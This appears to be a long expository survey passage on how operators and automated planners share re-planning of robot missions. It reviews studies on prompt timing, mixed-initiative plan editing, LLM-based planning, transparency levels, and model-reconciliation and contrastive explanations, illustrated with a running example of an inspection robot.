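This is a form of consent, but the vehicles keep following the last approved plan while a prompt is unanswered. An operator who ignores a prompt loses only the improvement the new plan would have brought. Robot 3, by contrast, stood still at the scaffolding until the operator answered.

Normally, the button flashes when the planner predicts that a new plan will perform at least 10% better than the current one. In the experiments, the researchers replaced this rule with prompts at fixed intervals.

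### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested prompting operators to re-plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each of the 31 participants trained for about half an hour and then completed a ten-minute mission at each interval, in varying order. The planner could typically find a nominally better plan every ten seconds, but the software withheld new plans until the next prompt. The researchers measured workload as the percentage of the mission that an operator spent busy with tasks, excluding time spent only watching.

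More frequent prompts raised workload and lowered mission performance. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) also report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that the planner frustrated about 35% of participants.

Performance also depended on what the researchers called consensus, meaning agreement between the operator and the planner about when to consider a new plan. An operator could be in consensus and still reject the proposed plan. Nine of the 31 participants generally reviewed plans when prompted. These consenters, as the researchers called them, changed the proposed schedule about a third of the time. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. Consenters performed significantly better and had a lower workload. Cummings, Clare and Hart conclude that operators who ignore prompts and re-plan rapidly on their own initiative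 increase their workload and limit the vehicles' performance.

This does not show that following prompts caused the better results, because participants sorted themselves into the groups. The consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. Skill at fast computer tasks might explain both why the consenters followed the prompts and why they performed better.

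In a later experiment with the same simulation, Clare (2013, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*) found that frequent gamers were more likely to trust the automation too much. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. Looking at a plan when prompted seems most useful when the operator is still prepared to disagree with it.

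Cummings, How and colleagues estimated how much such disagreement helped by comparing the nine consenters with one perfectly obedient operator, who accepted every plan almost immediately over 27 missions and never added a search task. The consenters found up to 50% more targets. They also covered up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, though at 120 seconds the difference was not significant (p = 0.411). They did not improve on the planner at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones. The comparison leaves out the 22 participants who did worse, so it shows what the best operators can add. Some of the gain may also have come from search tasks the consenters created on their own initiative.

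The consenters were busy for only 44% of the mission on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop. Yet they covered less area when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120. The obedient operator's vehicles also tended to cover more area when prompts were further apart, although this operator spent almost no time on decisions. Cummings, How and colleagues suggest that this is because the vehicles search in their spare time, and less frequent re-plans delay the other tasks that would take them away from searching. If so, frequent re-planning can harm part of a mission even when it takes almost none of the operator's time. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the interval's overall effect on area covered was not statistically significant (p = 0.171).

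### Letting operators set the rate

Clare and colleagues then gave 29 operators a dial for choosing the interval. They could set it anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%), and only two never used it. When operators used it, they changed the interval 2.4 times per mission on average.

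| Starting interval | Operators who left it unchanged | Median of operators' average intervals | Median final interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 69 seconds |

No single interval suited everyone. On average, operators lengthened the short intervals to 71 and 81 seconds and shortened the long one to 94 seconds. The starting interval still had a significant influence on the final one, which Clare and colleagues call a framing effect. Part of this effect may be inertia, because the figures include missions in which the operator never changed the interval.

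The starting interval had no significant effect on how often operators opened the comparison screen (p = 0.466), which they could do without a prompt. They could also ignore prompts. But operators who started at 120 seconds differed more from one another in how often they re-planned.

Performance depended on the starting interval between prompts. When the dial started at 30 seconds, operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the smallest share of the time. They destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds than at any other setting. The area covered did not differ significantly. The reason for these effects is unclear, because operators re-planned about equally often on average whatever the starting interval, and the intervals they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. Early prompts may have distracted operators before they adjusted the dial.

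Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial did not improve performance overall. It may have helped with workload. Shorter fixed intervals raised workload in the first experiment, but in the follow-up, workload did not differ significantly between the starting intervals. This evidence is indirect, because the follow-up had no group without a dial.

The best rate also depends on what the mission is for. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier paper on the follow-up, reports that with more re-planning the vehicles destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. A designer who lets operators adjust the rate still has to choose the starting value carefully, since many operators will not change it.

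### When a prompt is worth sending

A prompt takes up the operator's attention whether or not the new plan is better, but a late prompt leaves the robot on a bad plan for longer. A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how to weigh these two effects.

Suppose Robot 3 is on a slow but usable route when its planner finds a shortcut. As before, p is the probability that the planner's advice is right, H is the operator's hit rate and C is the correct rejection rate. Let G be the time the robot saves if the operator accepts a good shortcut, and L the time it loses if the operator accepts a bad one. The prompt takes up a seconds of the operator's attention, and each of those seconds is worth w seconds of robot time. If the operator rejects the shortcut, the robot stays on its current route and gains nothing. The prompt is then worth sending if

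- pHG − (1 − p)(1 − C)L > aw

In the earlier example of 100 prompts without explanations, p = 0.8, H = 0.9 and C = 0.75. If a good shortcut saves 120 seconds and a bad one wastes 100, the expected benefit is 86.4 − 5, or about 81 seconds per prompt. The operator needs 30 seconds to judge the route and another 10 to get back into the radio log, so each prompt takes 40 seconds of attention.

In a quiet period, when a second of the operator's attention is worth one second of robot time, the prompt takes up 40 seconds of robot time and the planner should send it. If the other three robots are all waiting for help, each second of attention delays all three, so the same prompt takes up 120 seconds of robot time and the planner should hold it back. The smallest saving that justifies a prompt rises from about 63 seconds to 174. A fixed rule like the 10% improvement in OPS-USERS cannot adjust to the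 number of robots waiting.

Clare's computer model of OPS-USERS operators also suggests that prompts should become rarer as operators get busier. In the model, extra interventions improve the search until the operator is busy about 70% to 80% of the time. Beyond that, an operator who responds to poor results by intervening more makes the results worse. The model's equations include an overload effect above 70% busy time, so the model illustrates this danger but is not independent evidence for it.

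The planner can also delay a prompt until the operator is free. Suppose the shortcut saves one second less for every second of delay. If the other robots are moving again after 30 seconds, the expected benefit is still about 60 seconds and the time lost to the prompt has fallen to 40, so the prompt is worth sending. After 60 seconds, the expected benefit is only 38 seconds, which is less than the 40 lost, so the planner should drop the prompt.

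Timed prompts require a different calculation, because the planner sends them without knowing whether anything has changed. Suppose a change makes Robot 3's plan outdated every 600 seconds on average, and the robot loses half a second for each second it stays on an outdated plan. Each prompt costs 40 seconds. With prompts every T seconds, a change waits T/2 seconds on average for the next one, so

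- cost per second = 40/T + (0.5/600) × T/2

The best interval between prompts is T = √(2 × 40 × 600/0.5), or about 310 seconds. This assumes that two changes seldom occur between prompts and that the operator always adopts the better plan. If each prompt took four times as long, the best interval would double. An interval of 30 seconds would be impossible here, because each prompt takes 40 seconds of the operator's time.

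At the best interval, timed prompts lose about 0.26 seconds of robot time per second. A trigger that detected every change at once and gave no false alarms would lose 40/600, or about 0.07. If it did give false alarms, it would still lose less time than timed prompts as long as there were fewer than about three for every real change.

No trigger based on the planner's map could have detected the crew with the hoses. The operator could have paused Robot 3 without a prompt. An occasional timed prompt would give an operator who had forgotten the crew's radio call another chance to notice the problem.

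## How the operator and the planner work out a new plan

The plan proposed with a re-plan prompt is often only a starting point. In mixed-initiative planning, the operator and the software both contribute to the plan, and either can propose changes.

### What each side contributes

A planner can compare far more options than a person, but it scores them only on the quantities its designers chose. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) call such software brittle because it cannot account for anything the designers left out. The hosing in the loading bay is one example.

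In the OPS-USERS simulation, the time needed to compute a search path grows exponentially with the path's length, so each vehicle plans only four waypoints ahead and may overlook distant areas. An operator who sees the whole map can send vehicles to those areas.

This may partly explain why the consenters in Cummings and colleagues' comparison found more targets than the perfectly obedient operator. Their lead stayed above 20% at every prompting interval, even where they covered no more area, so they probably chose better places and times to search. They had little room to improve tracking, because the planner already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people and software should share the searching, software should do the tracking, and people should identify the targets.

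### Ways to answer a proposal

Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) study robot teams for offshore energy platforms. They want supervisors to be able to choose among alternative plans, modify a plan, approve part of it, or redefine its goals and the rules of thumb behind it. The table applies these options to Robot 3 and lists some ways of modifying a plan separately.

| What the operator does | Example | What the planner does next |
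|---|---|---|
| Chooses among alternatives | Picks the long way round over the loading bay | Carries out the chosen plan |
| Accepts part of the plan | Lets Robot 3 go as far as the loading bay door | Plans the rest from there |
| Adds a constraint | "Stay out of the loading bay until 10:30" | Searches for a plan that obeys it |
| Changes the goal | Sends Robot 3 to Pump 14 instead | Plans a route to the new goal |
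| Changes the weights | Makes saving battery count for more than speed | Scores the routes again |
| Asks about another plan | "Why not wait for the scaffolding to come down?" | Gives the reason, or the change that would make it possible |

In OPS-USERS, operators can try out a change before committing to it. If the planner has left a task out of the schedule, they can drag it in, and the planner tries to fit it. If there is not enough time or fuel, or if more important tasks are in the way, the task comes back out.

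### Choosing between finished plans

Choosing from a short list is the quickest of these options. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a display designed for fighter pilots who direct several drones from the cockpit. It shows the current plan beside the proposed ones. Each plan has an expected success rate, and bars below the rate show how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how risky it is. Icons under the bars turn yellow or red to mark problems with, for example, timing or the drones' safety. Pilots can click on an icon for details.

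In one example, a missile site appears near an airfield that eight drones are about to attack. The current plan's expected success falls, and the planner offers Plan A and Plan B. The pilot can compare the two plans' routes on a map, as well as the timing of each drone's tasks.

The overall success rate may not reflect a pilot's priorities. In another illustration, a plan has 60% compliance with its objectives, 80% risk and a 40% success rate. Weighting objectives and safety equally would give this rate, since 40 is the average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. A pilot who cares more about losing drones might prefer a plan with a lower overall rate. Ernst and colleagues recognise that pilots must judge such trade-offs themselves. They developed the display with fighter pilots but have not yet evaluated it with them.

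A short list is also of little use if every plan on it has the same flaw. For example, if the planner has no information about the hosing, all its proposals may go through the loading bay.

### Adding a constraint

Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, tested whether people could supply information that a planner lacked. They showed 24 participants plans for drones that had to photograph ships and visit or supply friendly sites. Each of the six tasks came with news that the planner's model could not represent, such as fog over two squares of the map. Because the planner had no concept of fog, participants had to turn the news into instructions about the drones, such as not photographing a target in those squares.

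The researchers translated the instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about a whole sequence of events, such as "at some point" or "never". They then ran the planner again. They scored each plan by giving points for completed tasks and deducting one for each action, allowing for the chance that something would go wrong. On average, the new plans scored 10.2% higher than the originals, but 8.2% below the best possible plans. Only nine of the 144 sets of instructions failed to improve the plan, and one made it worse.

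Most instructions described a result and left the planner to work out how to achieve it. In the fog task, this produced slightly better plans than those participants had drawn by hand, because the planner found a shorter path. In a task with an armed hostile ship, it produced worse plans, because the instructions did not make the drones behave as intended. Singh and colleagues believe participants could have corrected these instructions if they had seen the resulting plans.

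In the later tasks, participants used more instructions of this kind, and the plans also differed more from what they had drawn. Singh and colleagues warn that such surprises could reduce trust, but they did not measure trust.

Their method is too slow for an operator with a robot waiting. Participants took 30 to 40 minutes over the six tasks, and the researchers needed another 30 minutes to translate the answers. Planning with the added constraints took 55 seconds on average, compared with about half a second without them.

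### When the goals conflict

A new constraint can leave the planner with no acceptable plan, and the operator must then drop at least one requirement. Suppose the operator wants Robot 3 to photograph Pump 12 by 10:10, inspect Pump 14 by 10:20 and stay out of the loading bay. The route around the loading bay is too slow to meet either deadline, so the operator must either let the robot through the bay or give up both deadlines.

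*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds conflicts between goals and the smallest sets of goals a person could drop to resolve them. The person looks at a sample plan, asks why it misses a goal or how to include that goal, and chooses which goals the next plan must meet. In one example, a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner and learns that this would mean cancelling the children's sports match. People in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a component that suggests some.

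The planner may also be unable to answer a question because its model lacks the concepts the question uses. An operator might ask about "the far side of the structure" when the model contains only numbered waypoints. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes a way to automatically add concepts of space and time to the models of underwater robots. In a qualitative user study, the added concepts helped people say what they wanted from a mission and made the explanations more relevant.

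*Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, still being built, that covers more of the process. Software called a task-bot helps the operator specify a mission and explains the resulting plan. The operator can then explore alternatives. The paper illustrates the tool with a worked example, which does not show whether operators would make better plans with it.

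People sometimes discover what they want only while planning. *A Driver-in-the-Loop Study of Human-AI Joint Replanning* (2025) investigates what people and AI need from each other when goals evolve, constraints are ambiguous and the surroundings change. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) concludes that planning tools must let people introduce and refine constraints as they go. According to the paper, this should also apply to other tasks with open-ended goals, but not to tasks whose goals and constraints are fully specified from the start. Robot 3's detour falls between these two kinds of task, because its destination is fixed but the operator may remember the crew with the hoses only when they see a route through the loading bay.

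### Changing the weights

A constraint rules plans out, while a change of weights alters how the planner ranks the plans that remain. Many planners score a plan as a weighted sum:

- score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is how well the plan does on one objective, and each w is how much that objective counts. Suppose the hosing is over and Robot 3 can take either route. The loading bay route is fast but has a steep ramp, so it scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for saving battery. The longer route is flat, so it scores 0.7 for saving battery, but only 0.3 for speed.

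| Weight on speed | Weight on battery | Loading bay | Long way round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.46 | Loading bay |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.58 | Long way round |

The planner switches routes when the weight on speed crosses 0.4, where both routes score 0.54. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore doesn't change the route, but lowering it from 0.41 to 0.39 does. An operator who doesn't know where the switch happens could find this confusing.

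Some plans can never get the highest total, whatever the weights. If a third route scores 0.5 on both objectives, its total is always 0.5, while the better of the other two always totals at least 0.54. Yet an operator who wants to avoid both a late arrival and a flat battery may like the third route best. The operator could select it with a constraint that both scores be at least 0.4, which only this route meets.

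### Changing the objectives during a mission

Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested adjustable weights in OPS-USERS with 30 participants, mostly students. The planner could pursue five objectives: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Each objective had a weight of 1 when selected and 0.05 when not, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when not selected.

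Each participant used one of three versions of the planner. The fixed version did not let operators change the objectives, the single-choice version let them select one at a time, and the multiple-choice version let them select any combination. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with the same orders throughout and one with new orders every five minutes.

In an earlier account of the experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) argued that giving the planner the operator's objectives could reduce the mental steps needed to judge a plan. But the three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance.

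Situation awareness did differ between the groups. The researchers measured it by how accurately operators answered questions about the mission and how often they correctly relabelled unknown targets after receiving new information. The multiple-choice group answered questions more accurately than the other two, though one of these differences was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Both groups with adjustable objectives relabelled targets more accurately than the fixed group (p = 0.003 for multiple choice and p = 0.019 for single choice).

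When ordered to search for new targets, single-choice operators found more in the first five minutes than the other groups did. But three of them later destroyed hostile targets against orders, which nobody in the other groups did. Single-choice operators also changed the objectives an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for multiple-choice operators. Clare and colleagues suggest that these frequent changes made errors more likely.

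The adjustable versions did not measurably increase workload, and their users sometimes answered messages faster. The multiple-choice group rated its own performance and confidence highest, but it was not significantly more satisfied with the plans. One member wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in performance. The performance measures may also leave out things that operators care about. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions. The plans scored best on mission time and target value when people could not change the weights, but participants had also been considering risk, which the score did not include.

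The evidence that situation awareness improved is stronger, but it does not show why. Operators may have learned more about the mission by thinking about its priorities, without understanding the planner any better.

### Stating an intent in words

Check boxes limit operators to the objectives on the screen. Clare and colleagues report that Hanson and colleagues observed people planning drone routes and found that they thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimisation, so ordinary language may suit operators better than check boxes. Hastie and colleagues note that speech also leaves the operator's hands free. This would help someone typing a radio log, though talking to a robot could make it harder to listen to the radio.

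Language models can translate what the operator says into formal rules for a conventional planner. Fouilhé and colleagues' system turns "never bring kids shopping" into a rule that the children are never at the store. Singh and colleagues did this kind of translation by hand. A plan could satisfy a mistranslated rule without doing what the operator asked, so the operator needs a way to check the translation.

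Other systems have the language model write the plan itself. Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, use one to decide the order in which two robot arms take apart electric-car batteries. The full system works in six steps:

1. Cameras and recognition software find the parts and write their names and positions as text.
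2. The operator types what to remove, such as a battery cell.
3. A language model writes six candidate lists of parts to remove, adding any screws or cables that must come off first.
4. The same model, with different instructions, checks the lists for invented parts, duplicates and mistakes in the order. It returns the first list that passes, or nothing if none does.
5. A simple program deletes any part that does not appear in the text from the first step.
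6. The operator reads the list and presses "Go" if it is right.

Operators can also write the full order themselves, give part of it, or interrupt the robots with a new request. Separate software plans the arms' movements and checks for collisions.

The researchers tested the planning on 600 requests covering 200 real scenes. A single list from the model was completely correct 76.1% of the time. The full system raised this to 82.4% but increased the average time per request from 5.6 seconds to 32.7. More than one list in six was still wrong after both automatic checks, so the operator's review matters. The checks cover only text, so a list can pass even if an arm cannot reach one of the parts.

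These figures come from a fairly small model running on a desktop computer, and stronger models might do better. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) found large differences between models in planning underwater inspections. Each model had five attempts at planning a more complicated mission, and only GPT-OSS produced any plans that would have completed it. Llama 3 often added redundant steps.

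### The battery pilot study

Erdogan and colleagues also tested the full system with seven people who had no experience of controlling robots. Each typed one request for each arm, and all 14 resulting plans matched what the participants wanted. They took an average of 197.86 seconds to reach a correct plan and press "Go". An expert who chose the parts and entered their coordinates by hand took about 300 seconds. Participants rated their workload at 14.95 out of 100 on average.

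The comparison with the expert is only a rough guide. It rests on three runs by one person, and the participants did not try another interface. The low workload rating also has no baseline, and participants had no side task.

The pilot also doesn't show whether people would catch a bad plan, because all 14 plans were correct. The requests were probably easier than those in the larger test, since 14 correct plans in a row would have had only about a 7% chance at that difficulty. Participants new to the work might also overlook a missing screw in a list that otherwise matched their request.

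The time per plan matters more when one person supervises several robots. If each plan took 198 seconds of attention, an operator with four workstations could keep up only if each workstation ran unattended for almost ten minutes between plans. The operator could do other work while the model was computing, but would then have to remember the request well enough to check the list.

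## What a robot can show or explain about its plan

An operator can check a proposed plan only against what the screen shows. For each re-plan, the designer must decide how much of the planner's reasoning to display, which facts to highlight and when to present them.

### Three levels of transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information a robot can display into three levels. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced it in 2014 and based it on the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and predicting. Level 1 covers the robot's goals and actions, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it predicts. Designers can also show the robot's uncertainty at any level.

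| Information | What the operator learns | What the screen could show for Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | What the robot is doing, and what for | "Going to Pump 12 to photograph the gauge. New route: loading bay." |
| Level 2 | Why it is doing this | "Scaffolding blocks the east corridor. Loading bay is the shortest open route on the map." |
| Level 3 | What the planner expects to happen | "Enters loading bay at 10:05. Reaches Pump 12 four minutes late." |
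| Uncertainty | How far the other lines may be wrong | "Obstacle 90% likely to be solid. No information about work in the loading bay." |

The time at level 3 is probably the most useful line for this operator, because it matches the time in the radio log when the crew will start hosing. The level 2 line is true, but it gives the operator little reason to doubt the route. The note about missing information would also help, but a planner can display it only if its designers anticipated that gap.

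In some experiments, operators chose plans more accurately with SAT-based displays, but adding a level does not always increase trust. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations in a self-driving car at three levels similar to those of SAT. In one scenario, the lowest level was "Running pedestrian detected", the next added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the highest added a 90% risk of hitting them. Participants trusted the car most with the middle level. The paper suggests that they could already predict the danger, so the risk figure gave them no new information. Robot 3's operator can't easily guess when the robot will reach the loading bay, so level 3 adds more information there.

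Layout also affects how easily an operator can use the information. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a display for people supervising several small drones. It paired each event with the action a drone took in response, which kept the explanations short and helped participants tell the drones' actions apart. For Robot 3, a pair might read "scaffolding found: rerouted through loading bay". Participants' workload still rose as the number of autonomous actions and explanations increased.

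### Correcting the operator's model

The SAT model describes kinds of information, but it doesn't help a designer choose among the hundreds of facts behind a route. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose choosing the facts that the operator has wrong. A model here is everything a planner reasons from: the starting situation, the goals, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The operator also has a model of the robot's task, and when the two models differ, a plan that is best in the robot's model may look like a mistake to the operator.

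Suppose Robot 3 and its operator have these travel times in mind:

| Route to Pump 12 | Robot 3's model | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| East corridor | Blocked | 5 minutes |
| Loading bay | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| North passage | 12 minutes (new speed limit) | 7 minutes |
| Yard | 14 minutes (one gate is shut) | 11 minutes |

Model reconciliation would then work like this:

1. The planner finds the best route in the robot's model, which is the loading bay at 9 minutes.
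2. It finds the best route in the operator's model, which is the east corridor at 5 minutes. The loading bay is not the best route there, so the operator needs an explanation.
3. It lists the differences between the models as separate corrections: the corridor is blocked, the north passage takes 12 minutes, and the yard takes 14.
4. It tries each correction alone. If the operator learns only that the corridor is blocked, the north passage looks best at 7 minutes. With either of the other corrections, the corridor still looks best.
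5. It tries pairs. Once the operator knows about both the corridor and the north passage, the loading bay is the best route, ahead of the yard at 11 minutes. The search stops.

The screen then shows "East corridor blocked. North passage now takes 12 minutes." It leaves out the correction about the yard because it would not change the operator's choice.

In symbols, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's model is R, the operator's is H, and the robot's plan π\* is the cheapest in R. The planner looks for the smallest set of corrections E, all of them true in R, for which

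- C(π\*, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

where H + E is the operator's model after the corrections. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps essentially the same definition.

An explanation is complete if it satisfies this equation. Giving the operator all three corrections would be complete, but the two on the screen are the minimal complete explanation. A simpler method would correct only the operator's beliefs about actions in the plan. Here it would produce no corrections, because the operator is already right about the loading bay, so the operator would still prefer the corridor.

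A correction that a person learns later can undo a minimal explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. It must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this needs only one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, to accept a plan in which the robot tucks its arm and drives off. But if the person later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan seems to be missing a step. A longer explanation prevents this by adding that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it.

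Tests of the search used standard planning problems. In a block-stacking domain with ten differences between the models, minimal explanations contained two or three corrections, and the shortest monotonic ones contained three to five. The search can be slow because the planner must check whether the plan is still the best one after each combination of corrections. In one series of tests, raising the number of differences from three to ten increased the search time for one problem from 18 seconds to almost two hours. An operator whose robot is waiting would need a faster approximation.

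A bigger limitation for re-planning is that the search assumes the robot's model is right and only moves the operator's model towards it. It also leaves out anything the two models seem to agree on. The explanation for Robot 3 therefore doesn't mention the planner's assumption that the loading bay is clear, which is the one assumption the operator could have corrected. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the person may respond by asking for a change to the robot's model, but their algorithm does not look for such changes.

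### Choosing a plan the operator expects

A robot can avoid a long explanation by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the operator. Researchers call such a plan explicable. It may cost more than the best plan, and sometimes the robot cannot carry out the expected plan at all. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches by choosing a plan and an explanation together. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one in the operator's corrected model. Among the combinations that qualify, the planner picks the one with the lowest value of

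- number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

The designer sets α, the number of corrections worth making to save one unit of cost. At α = 0, the planner minimises explanation and ignores the extra cost.

Robot 3 cannot drive through the scaffolding, so even the plan closest to the operator's expectations needs one correction. After learning that the corridor is blocked, the operator would expect the robot to take the north passage, which takes 3 minutes longer than the loading bay, so its total is 1 + 3α. The loading bay needs two corrections and wastes no time, so its total is 2. The planner chooses the loading bay if α is above 1/3, meaning that saving 3 minutes matters more than avoiding a second correction.

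In the paper's example, a robot has to photograph something in a damaged building, and rubble blocks the route its supervisor expects it to take. It can clear rubble from another passage, which takes more work but needs only one correction to the supervisor's map. Or it can go through a gap where a wall has collapsed, which takes less work but needs three corrections.

Across a set of similar maps, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully expected plans cost 16 and needed none. On a map with these average values, the planner would choose the expected plan for α below about 0.13, the compromise up to 0.5, and the best plan above that. The paper acknowledges that its formula includes the number of corrections but not how hard each one is to understand. An operator typing a radio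 log may find one unfamiliar correction harder to absorb than three obvious ones.

### Estimating what the operator believes

Both methods depend on the operator's model, which the robot can only estimate. If Robot 3's estimate wrongly includes the speed limit in the north passage, the robot will explain only that the corridor is blocked. The operator, who hasn't heard about the speed limit, will still think the north passage is two minutes faster and may override a good plan.

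Some teams do start with the same information. In a search-and-rescue mission, for example, the supervisor and the robot may both begin with the building's blueprint, and the robot can record what it has found since. That record would include Robot 3's scaffolding, but not what the operator has heard over the radio.

Later researchers look for an explanation that works for every model the operator might have, rather than assuming a single known one. If Robot 3's planner cannot determine whether the operator knows about the speed limit, it includes the limit in its explanation. At worst, the operator reads one unnecessary fact, but with twenty such doubts the explanation could become too long to be useful. Other researchers match the level of detail to how much the listener knows about the task. A robot could also infer the operator's beliefs from their past choices or ask about them, though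 a question also takes up attention.

The method also assumes that people can work out the best plan in their own model as well as the planner can. Several sets of corrections may be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these sets more than others, although they are equivalent in theory. The algorithm can allow for this by penalizing some corrections more than others, but somebody has to find out which ones operators prefer.

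### The search-and-rescue study

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (2019). In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot. Each had an accurate map of a damaged building and had to mark changes on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that 12 plans were correct and the best available.

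Twelve participants could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly corrected every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimal ones. People therefore don't always keep explanations short when they have no reason to. Participants largely agreed that map corrections were necessary, but were less sure that they were sufficient. Some added other reasons in writing, such as how much worse an alternative route would be. Everyone was told to mark changes on the map, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have thought to do so on their own.

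In the second experiment, 27 people played the supervisor outside the building. Each saw 12 maps with a plan drawn on them and judged whether each plan was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty. The explanations showed all the corrections, a minimal complete set, or a set that was sometimes too small to prove that the plan was the best.

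People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when an explanation proved only that the plan would work. Most participants found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

Participants' requests for explanations fitted the theory less well. They asked for one about a third of the time when the plan was the best on their own map, and only about 60% of the time when it was not. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this is because people are not perfect planners and the scoring made participants cautious.

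The robot's map was always right and every plan was feasible, so trusting the robot more was sensible. The experiment therefore could not test whether corrections help a supervisor catch a robot's mistake. Participants also had no side task.

### Why this plan and not that one

The robot can let the operator ask about the plan they expected instead of guessing what it was. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why A rather than B?", where B is the alternative the person has in mind. The alternative changes what counts as a good answer. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed anything at all.

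People often ask contrastive questions about plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 (90%) were contrastive questions about the plan. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action instead of leaving it out. Another 35 asked why it used one action instead of another. Participants were already familiar with the planner's model, but people still learning how a planner works may ask more about how it makes decisions in general.

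Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by making a new plan. Suppose the operator asks why Robot 3 is not using the north passage. The software turns the question into a constraint, that the route must include the north passage, and adds it to a copy of the planner's model. The planner solves this altered problem and finds a route that takes 12 minutes, three minutes longer than the original. The screen shows the two plans side by side, with their durations and with colours marking any actions that the new plan adds, removes or reschedules. The operator can then ask another question, add another constraint or adopt the new plan.

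This adds little to the planning time in most cases. In tests with randomly generated questions, the median increase was under 4 seconds for every problem. The largest single increase was 117 seconds, and some questions made planning faster.

The approach needs no estimate of the operator's model, but it does need operators to ask questions, and someone who sees nothing odd about the loading bay will not question it. The robot also answers from the same map it used for the original plan, so an operator who asks why it isn't avoiding the loading bay will learn that avoiding it takes three minutes longer, but will not be told about the hosing. An operator who remembers the crew now has an alternative plan ready to use, and would be right to prefer it. Krarup and colleagues accept that people may finish the process convinced that their own plan is better.

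Comparing two routes by length is harder when the outcomes are uncertain. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, study robots that observe only part of their situation and follow a policy, a rule for acting on whatever they learn. The user supplies an alternative path, and the software compares it with the robot's policy using expected values of features that matter to the task. Robot 3's screen might show that the loading bay takes 9 minutes on average with a 10% chance of a blockage, and the north passage 12 minutes with a 2% chance.

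### Explaining one step at a time

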